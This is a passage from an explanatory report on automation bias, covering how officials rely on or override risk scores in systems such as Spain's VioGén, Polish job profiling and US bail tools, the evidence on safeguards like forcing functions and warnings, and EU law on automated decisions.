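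The score may still be useful despite these deaths. Women rated medium or above made up 17 per cent of active cases but 44 per cent of the deaths, so they died at nearly four times the rate of women with the two lowest ratings. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the caseload come from different years. It may also understate how well the score separates the two groups, since the women with higher ratings had more protection.

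Even with a good score, an officer would find it almost impossible to predict murder, because the 247 deaths amount to only about 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women in the system. If she could identify a group in ten times as much danger as the average, 997 of every 1,000 women in it would still survive. A higher rating doesn't guarantee safety either. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died when her home burned down. The police arrested her former partner.

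The ministry replied to the Times that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. These are fair objections to counting every death as the software's mistake. The ministry could resolve most of these questions by publishing the last rating before each death, its date, and whether an officer had changed it.

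It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to 15 per cent since 2007, and that VioGén's contribution is beyond dispute. Part of the fall may well be due to the system, which also gives police standard protective measures and deadlines. But Spain has no comparable group of women whom police protected without using a score. The rate would also fall if more women now report violence at an earlier or milder stage. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that hardly any critics thought things would be better without VioGén, and that a more common complaint was that few officers had training in this kind of violence.

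Outsiders have had little chance to settle the matter. Eticas Foundation's *Eticas Audit of VioGen* (2024) reports that the foundation offered the ministry an internal audit, which never took place. In 2021 the foundation began an "adversarial" audit, conducted from outside without the system owner's cooperation, together with an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence. Sánchez's *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical incidents in both versions of the system. Those records could reveal technical breakdowns, but not how often officers followed a score that was too low even though the system was working as designed.

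### A score that can no longer be zero

Police began using a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), and a new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. The protocol abolishes the "negligible" risk level, leaving four levels. The stated reason is that the label seemed inconsistent with the serious attacks some women suffered after receiving it. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police must also enter more information about each woman.

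Changing the label from "no risk" to "low risk" may make officers more careful, since "low risk" is a weaker reason to close a file. But it doesn't help them distinguish between women rated low risk, and shortly before the change about 85 per cent of women were in the lowest categories. The protocol divides the new low level in two, but the division depends on whether a court has ordered protective measures rather than on how much danger a woman is in.

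The protocol requires the officer to make the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, based on the available information and her own knowledge and experience. The system does not learn from new cases, and its cut-off points stay fixed until the ministry changes them. The definition of risk assessment now refers to officers modifying the result, whereas the older manual referred to them correcting it upwards. The 95 per cent figure predates these provisions.

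El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reported in January 2026 that ministry officials would drop indicators that had lost their statistical importance and add others, including attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, digital violence and threats to kill the children. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reported that, in the same month, a man killed a 33-year-old woman with a low risk rating in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga. The new indicators matter for overrides because officers should have raised scores that left out facts such as strangulation.

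A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche is now testing how well each indicator predicts new violence, and whether AI would improve the predictions. The team's director said in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry had set one non-negotiable condition, that an algorithm must not decide alone. By December 2026 the acting ministry had studied dozens of murders and attempted murders and was preparing a new assessment protocol. The next government will be responsible for introducing it, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026).

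The caseload has grown from about 92,000 active cases in mid-2024 to more than 109,000 in 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). Unless the number of trained officers has grown as fast, each officer has less time per case to look for reasons to disagree with the risk score.

### Three profiles in Polish job centres

From 2014, every unemployed person who registered at a Polish job centre received one of three profiles. A clerk collected 24 answers, some from the registration form and the rest in an interview. Software turned them into points for the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work. People with the first profile needed little help, and those with the second could get most of what the job centre offered, such as training. About a third of people had the third profile, which made them eligible for little more than a few special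 programmes, and many job centres ran none of these.

Polish clerks could change an unemployed person's computer-generated profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to official figures cited in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The foundation said clerks rarely made changes because they had too little time to think about individual cases, feared trouble with their superiors if they departed from the result, and believed that a computer's classification was objective.

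Only the last of these is automation bias in the usual sense. If a clerk thinks a profile is wrong but accepts it for fear of her manager, she is more like the insurance employee with a 1 per cent target than the student in the flight simulator. The low rate may also hide some disagreement, as in Spain. A clerk could get the software to produce the profile she wanted by rewording a question or suggesting an answer to the client.

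But the software probably wasn't right for 99 people in 100. It sorted everyone into three groups using 24 answers, and a single answer could put a person in a group that wasn't eligible for a training course. In 2018 Poland's Supreme Audit Office reported that more than four in ten job centres found the profiles useless in their daily work. A clerk who thinks a tool is useless may still accept its output because changing it takes more effort.

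The government abolished the profiles in 2019 because of a legal challenge. Poland's human rights commissioner had taken the profiling to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that only an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, could determine what data the job centres collected for it. Clerks could change a profile, but this had done little to protect people with the third profile, who also had no proper way to appeal.

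### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The county's model computes the score from public records on the people in the household. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

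During part of the tool's early use, a technical fault put wrong values in some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores they should have seen. The situation resembled the experiments with planted errors, but the errors were accidental and the cases involved real families and professional staff.

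Some reports had the same displayed score but different correct scores. If screeners had followed the displayed score, they would have sent the same share of these reports for investigation regardless of the correct score. Instead, they were more likely to send a report for investigation when its correct score was higher, and less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where departing from the default required a supervisor's approval.

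The result is the best evidence from public services that staff can tell when a score is wrong, but it covers only one kind of error. The fault corrupted the model's inputs, and screeners could see the correct version of many of the same records. A model can also be wrong with accurate inputs, because the family is unusual or the danger does not appear in public records. Screeners might be worse at spotting those errors, but they might also be better at it because they hear the caller's allegations, which the model does not use.

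The Associated Press, citing research from Carnegie Mellon University, reported in 2022 that screeners had disagreed with the score about a third of the time between 2016 and 2018. As part of that research, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If decisions had followed the score alone, the share of reports sent for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

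The workers explained that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. A family that depends on public services leaves more records than one that pays for private treatment, so the model has more data that can raise the family's score. The 20 points are partly hypothetical because the county never used the score alone to decide which reports to investigate. The figure therefore depends on the cutoff score the researchers chose to determine which reports would have been investigated.

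A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean better decisions, because some of the investigations that the workers dropped might have found a child in danger. The study's results on accuracy were mixed, depending on the measure. It is hard to judge whether decisions improved because the model predicts removal from home, which is itself a decision by the authorities. If they have been too quick to remove Black children, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will repeat their error.

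### A judge with and without a score

Bail decisions provide stronger evidence, because researchers have randomised who sees the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release a person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the chances of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. It then recommends a signed promise or cash bail.

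Between 2017 and 2019 the county gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from this period. The tool also produced recommendations for the odd-numbered cases, which the judge did not see. His decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of those cases, compared with just over 75 per cent of the cases in which he saw it.

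The experiment indicates that seeing the tool raised the judge's agreement with it by about six percentage points, and that the rest of the agreement came from the two reaching the same answer independently. The second figure alone would wrongly suggest that he followed the tool three times out of four. Nobody knows how often the police would agree with VioGén without seeing its score, because they always see it.

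If the judge demands cash, nobody learns whether the person would have behaved well after a release on a signature. Randomisation still lets the researchers test whether the tool improved the decisions, by comparing the two groups. Suppose each has 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, *N*, would have stayed out of trouble. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of those *N* people, and also 150 others who go on to offend. With the score, he releases 610 and 140. He demands cash needlessly from *N* − 600 people without the score and *N* − 610 with it. The score therefore prevents ten needless demands and ten mistaken releases, whatever *N* is.

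In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. They could only work out a range of possible results for the tool alone, but it generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. They also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which did worse too.

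By the measure used in the earlier sections, the judge made better decisions than the tool would have made alone, and seeing its recommendations didn't improve his decisions. He had information the tool lacked, including the police account of the arrest and the arguments of both lawyers. The finding comes from one county and essentially one judge, and the tool uses only a few facts. The judge may also have learned from the even-numbered cases how the tool would score the odd ones, which would make the two groups more alike. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues tested for such spillover and found none, but that they acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect it.

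Other judges do much worse when they depart from a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions elsewhere in the United States. They estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, seemingly because they used relevant private information and reacted less to striking recent events. If the Dane County judge was among that 10 per cent, his results are weak evidence about the average judge.

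### Overrides by race in Kentucky

From 2011, Kentucky judges had to consider a risk score, and release without a payment became the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could still require a payment if they gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their practice sharply at first, but much of the change faded as they drifted back towards their old habits, even though they still saw the scores.

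The departures also differed by race. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in bail grew after the reform, in large part because judges in counties with more white residents took up the default more readily. But the gap in overrides remained when she compared decisions by the same judge.

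In Allegheny County, officials narrowed the racial gap that the score would have produced, while in Kentucky they widened it. One possible reason is that the Kentucky default was lenient, so a judge who departed from it was usually being harsher. To find out which pattern it has, an agency would need to break down its overrides by group and direction, because an overall rate of 20 per cent could combine leniency for one group with severity for another.

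### When a flag makes the reviewer suspicious

In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, a risk score determined which families officials examined. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to rate applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The staff did not learn why an application had a high score.

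An official who opens a flagged file knows only that something is supposed to be wrong with it. She will probably find something, because most people's paperwork has gaps. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged families are cheating, and 30 per cent of honest families have a missing receipt or a wrong date. If she takes each fault as confirmation of the flag, she will wrongly accuse 27 of the 90 honest families and catch at most 10 that are cheating. The faults are evidence of fraud only if they are more common in fraudulent files than in honest ones, and she would have to look at unflagged files to know whether they are.

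For years the Dutch tax administration treated small errors as grounds for reclaiming a parent's whole childcare benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee had called it an unprecedented injustice. The risk model was only one cause, along with harsh rules and a hunt for fraud that officials and politicians had encouraged. But its flags made officials suspicious from the start, and without an explanation they couldn't check whether the suspicion had any basis.

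Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, mostly removed officials from the process. Staff had previously checked discrepancies between tax records and benefit claims, and often asked employers for payslips. The new system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$1,300 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for the next six appeared to have earned A$650 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The system sent the person a letter, and they had to prove that they owed nothing.

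The number of such reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At the old pace, staff had time to phone an employer, which would have exposed many of the errors. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Time, evidence and the cost of disagreeing

The four systems with a known rate of departure compare as follows:

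| System | Departures from the score | Time for each case | Evidence that does not pass through the score | Cost of departing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | About 5% | Sometimes hours, but officers are overstretched | Little, unless police question witnesses | More patrols and earlier reassessments |
| Job profiles, Poland | Under 1% | A short interview | Little beyond the clerk's impression | Possible trouble with superiors |
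| Child-welfare screening, Allegheny County | About a third | A call and a search of records | The caller's allegation | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| Bail, Dane County | About a quarter | A short hearing | Police account and lawyers' arguments | No formal cost |

The rates are not strictly comparable. A Spanish officer chooses among several risk levels, and for years could only raise the level the system assigned, while a judge chooses between two outcomes. Four systems are also far too few to separate the effects of time, evidence and cost.

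The time officials have seems to explain less than one might expect about how often they depart from a score. The Dane County judge had only a short hearing but departed from the tool often, while the police interviewed Escarraman for about five hours and still sent her away with a rating of negligible risk. The effort of overriding a score can't explain everything either, because screeners in Allegheny County went to their supervisors when they thought a high score was wrong.

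The explanation that best fits the pattern is that officials depart from a score more often when they have evidence the model lacks. In Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the official hears information that never enters the model. In Spain and Poland, most of the model's inputs come from the official's own questions, so she has little other evidence to contradict the score. Finding more would take time and effort, and an overstretched officer won't look for a neighbour to interview, especially if what the neighbour says will add to her work.

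Such pressure may also build up over the years. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that targets, lack of time and repeated experience of helpful outputs make deference a reasonable habit for an official. In his own research, people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece about American agencies and has no data on overrides, but the habit he describes would fit VioGén's history. Police were sceptical of it in 2007, according to officials who spoke to the Times, but within a few years it was part of their daily routine.

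## Which safeguards reduce wrong reliance?

A good safeguard makes people reject more wrong recommendations without making them reject more right ones. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 900 of 1,000 benefit claims, and a memo urging caution leads caseworkers to reject 100 more of its recommendations, more or less at random. Of those 100, 10 are wrong and 90 are right. An evaluator who looked only at the claims the model got wrong would conclude that the memo worked.

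### Deciding before seeing the answer

Requiring a caseworker to form her own view before seeing the recommendation makes her look at the evidence and gives her something to compare the recommendation with. Designers call such a step a *cognitive forcing function*, meaning anything built into a decision that interrupts a quick habit and makes the person think. Checklists and compulsory pauses are other examples.

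*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and chose a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing functions made others decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

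When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing function. The first group found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of these cases and the second in 27 per cent. People with no AI found it in 49 per cent, so forcing prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

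These results support deciding first less strongly than later writers often assume. The percentages combine all three forcing functions, which did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work as well as deciding first. For the full decision, including the substitute, people followed wrong advice 26 per cent of the time with forcing and 30 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

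Forcing also made little difference across all the meals. Participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall figure by almost five points, which implies that people with a forcing function did about five points worse when the AI was right. This rough calculation suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

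Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

### Forty heart sounds

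In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested deciding first as the only safeguard, using an AI that gradually broke down. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96 per cent.

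Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer, then saw the AI's and could change their own. In fact the researchers had set the AI's answers so that it got worse with each block of ten sounds, five of which were always abnormal:

| Block | AI's right answers | Normal sounds it called abnormal | Abnormal sounds it called normal | All sounds it called abnormal |
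|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI's bad advice probably caused the drop, rather than harder sounds or tiredness, because the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer did not get significantly worse in those initial answers. Deciding first did not help overall. In the last block, those who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

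Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the machine together should beat the machine alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants did less well than the machine, which was right 90 per cent of the time. In the other three blocks, they beat the machine but did worse than people had done unaided.

In the group that decided first, participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, which may be one reason for this result. Their response was reasonable given what they had read. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. She would expect to be wrong and the AI right in 19.2 per cent of cases, and the reverse in only 3.2 per cent. When they disagree, she would therefore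 put the odds at six to one in favour of the AI. Deciding first shows her that they disagree but doesn't help her tell which of them is wrong.

The gap between 52 and 65 per cent is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. The difference is little more than one sound in ten. Each group had 24 people, and scores varied widely. The reported averages and spreads give a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups, but Schlicker and colleagues report no separate test of the last block.

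The trial is also better evidence about a machine whose performance collapses than about one that makes occasional mistakes. Only the first block resembled normal use, and it contained a single wrong answer. The blocks always came in the same order, and the participants had no patient to examine or question. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people could settle many disagreements by looking at the plate again.

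When a machine's advice is good, deciding before seeing it can take longer and make some decisions worse. In a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors were given difficult written cases and an assistant based on GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82, not a significant difference. Both groups did better than doctors with only conventional resources, who scored 75. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. Deciding first also took 92 seconds longer per case, excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

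Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it too stubbornly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions. The person's answer can also influence the machine. Doctors in Everett's trial pasted their own answers into the assistant, and judging by the transcripts, these seem to have affected its supposedly independent analysis. An office that wants an independent second opinion should have the model give its analysis without seeing the person's answer.

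The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that people should decide before seeing the machine's suggestion. Agudo and colleagues' finding that people follow wrong suggestions more when they see them before forming a view is still evidence for deciding first. Deciding first is most likely to help if people can do the task well unaided and can return to evidence that settles a disagreement. Otherwise, they may switch to the machine's answer once they see it.

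### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation should help a person notice flaws in the machine's reasoning, but only if the person reads it critically. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely do this for each recommendation and instead form a general impression of the machine's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

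Doctors respond to how good an explanation seems to them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the reasoning and answers of AI models. In the 265 cases where they preferred the visible reasoning of one model, o3, they ranked its answer first 58 per cent of the time. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, they ranked its answer first only once. But they trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones. Seeing the reasoning helps doctors judge an answer only to the extent that wrong answers come with worse reasoning.

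Explanations help most when checking them is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In a large maze, checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is much easier than finding a route. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They had little effect when checking took about as much work as solving the maze.

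A benefit office could apply this to the claimant whose file contains another man's wages. If the explanation reads "irregular income, high weight", the caseworker has nothing to check. If it gives the employer, the amount and the national insurance number on the wage record, she can compare that number with the claimant's in a few seconds. This requires someone to design explanations around the errors that staff can catch. Even a good explanation covers only the information the machine used, so it would not reveal a neighbour whom nobody had interviewed.

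### Showing doubt and routing doubtful cases

A machine can also display its confidence, so that people know which recommendations to check. In the meal experiment, one group saw the AI's explanation and, whenever its confidence was low, the confidence as well. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. People can learn from a percentage that they should check a recommendation, but it doesn't give them the time or evidence to do so.

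An office can send only the doubtful cases to people. Suppose the model is 95 per cent sure of 360 of a day's 400 files and 55 per cent sure of the other 40, and that these confidence figures are accurate. Each group then contains 18 errors. A caseworker who can properly check 48 files a day would find about four errors if she picked files at random, but about 18 if she checked the 40 doubtful files and eight others.

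In the true-or-false experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, dividing the cases in this way produced nearly all of the gain. Lång and colleagues (2023) tested routing in real work, in a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women. They used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, instead of always using two. Screening this way found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual method, and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so routing may not account for all of the improvement. A person still looked at every image, which many offices that adopt routing would want to avoid.

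The danger is that the machine will be confident and wrong, because hardly anyone opens the files it is confident about. In the example, those files contain the other 18 errors. Routing also depends on the machine's estimate of its own reliability, which can fail at the same time as the machine. On the *Rosco Poplar*, the receiver's accuracy estimate had frozen at a good value while its position was wrong. Offices that route cases therefore need to check a random sample of the confident ones too.

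### "20 per cent wrong" and "80 per cent correct"

A warning is the easiest safeguard to add, and EU law already treats awareness of automation bias as part of human oversight. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples, including ten of one kind that it always got wrong. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

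In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read neither. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two similar groups.

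| Experiment | Information about errors | Misclassified with the AI on | Misclassified after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error rather than accuracy. In their first experiment, people who read "20 per cent wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80 per cent correct", but the difference was not significant. The only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the assisted samples, where people who had read "20 per cent wrong" made fewer errors than those given no information. Earlier experiments on the wording produced conflicting results. Lacson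 and colleagues found in 2005 that the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid, while Kim and Song found that people accepted less advice after reading either version.

The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while people had the AI's advice. The warned and unwarned groups both made far more errors than people without the advice. The warning may have helped a little after the AI was turned off, because only the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never had its advice. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

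The warnings in the first two experiments seemed to help people catch errors rather than just reject more advice, since participants did about equally well with and without a warning on samples where the AI was right. However, the task was easy because anyone could look at the colours again. In a harder task, a warned person may know that one recommendation in five is wrong but not which one. Even in the easy task, students who had read nothing about errors estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, close to the true 17, and still followed its advice more often than the others.

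### Training and accountability

Training can let people experience a machine's failures instead of reading about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting one, though not all of it. The sample was too small to show reliably how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent.

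According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten AI suggestions in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues were always right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when a suggestion was wrong, so years of ordinary practice are no substitute for practice with an AI that makes mistakes. But trainees who see only failures may learn to distrust the AI altogether, so a course should mix wrong outputs with right ones and teach trainees how to tell them apart.

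Making people accountable has had mixed results. It had no significant effect on pilots in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. But in a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps the students had more room to improve, since pilots already answer for their flying every day. Accountability can also increase effort without improving judgment. At the Chinese lender, judging loan officers on the quality of their loans improved some overrides and worsened others.

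### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can mix outputs it knows are wrong into its reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Besides measuring performance, this makes targets less rare. In a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. The participants had no machine advising them, so the experiment supports the idea that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but it does not show how well planted errors would work against automation bias.

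If 20 of the 400 files a caseworker reviews each day contain planted errors, she spends 24 minutes a day on those files, at 72 seconds each. If her true rate of catching the errors is 60 per cent, one day's results would measure it only to within about 21 points either way, but a week's results, from 100 planted errors, would measure it to within about 10. The office must also make sure that no planted refusal ever reaches a claimant.

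A reviewer who rejects half of all proposals at random will catch about half of the planted errors, so the office should not score her on those alone. It should also plant files with proposals it knows are right, and count how many of those she rejects. By comparing the two rates, the office could see whether a new explanation, warning or course has improved her judgment or only made her more suspicious. The rates are valid only for errors like the planted ones. If the office plants only obvious mistakes, such as a missing signature, it will learn little about whether she notices another man's wages in a file.

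### What the organisation has to provide

All of these safeguards draw on the same limited time. Making a caseworker decide before she sees the machine's recommendation does no good if she has 72 seconds to both make her decision and compare the two. Lowering caseloads is an obvious remedy, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed and comes from short laboratory tasks rather than from people working through a month's backlog. A better test would be to give randomly chosen caseworkers fewer files for several months and compare how many planted errors they catch with how many their colleagues catch.

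People also need to be able to disagree without being punished for it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow a recommendation she doubts, and warnings and explanations don't remove that reason. The closest test of making disagreement easier is the slider in Costello and colleagues' credit experiment, which reduced payment defaults. The slider removed an administrative obstacle but did not address the fear of a lawsuit or a manager.

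Support for giving staff independent evidence comes from real work, not from a trial that gave it to some staff and withheld it from others. Screeners in Allegheny County could hear the caller and see the original records, and they partly corrected for wrong scores. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had independent evidence but did not use it. An organisation therefore has to supply a second source and make consulting it part of the job.

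Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. Their trial did not test this, but its design shows that what they monitor matters. A hospital that tracked only how often the AI called a sound abnormal would have seen 6, 7, 6 and 5 out of ten across four blocks. The last figure matches the true number of abnormal sounds, although the AI was wrong about every sound in that block.

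The participants' first answers would have revealed much more. If physicians were right 80 per cent of the time unaided and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, their first answers would differ from the AI's on 26 per cent of sounds in the first block and 80 per cent in the last. A single physician might blame the increase on her own performance that day. A hospital that collected first answers from 24 physicians would see disagreement rise for all of them and could switch the AI off.

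## What does the law require of the person who signs?

The EU has two main laws on using machines to make or prepare decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 regulates risky AI systems and requires people to oversee them. Both laws place their duties on organisations rather than on the caseworker or loan officer who signs, but whether an organisation has complied often depends on what that person can do and actually does.

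### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The rule does not cover a hurricane forecast because it is not a decision about an individual.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

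The rule applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". Under joint guidelines that Europe's data-protection regulators issued in 2018, an organisation can't escape the rule just by having someone click "approve", even though a literal reading of that phrase would allow it. Human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a machine's results without any real influence on them, the regulators treat the decisions as automated.

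If a caseworker signs 400 files a day but has time to check only 48, her involvement may be meaningful for those 48 but is a token gesture for the other 352. All 400 claimants get the same signed letter, so none of them can tell whether Article 22 protects them.

### How a score became a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

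The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so this was not in dispute.
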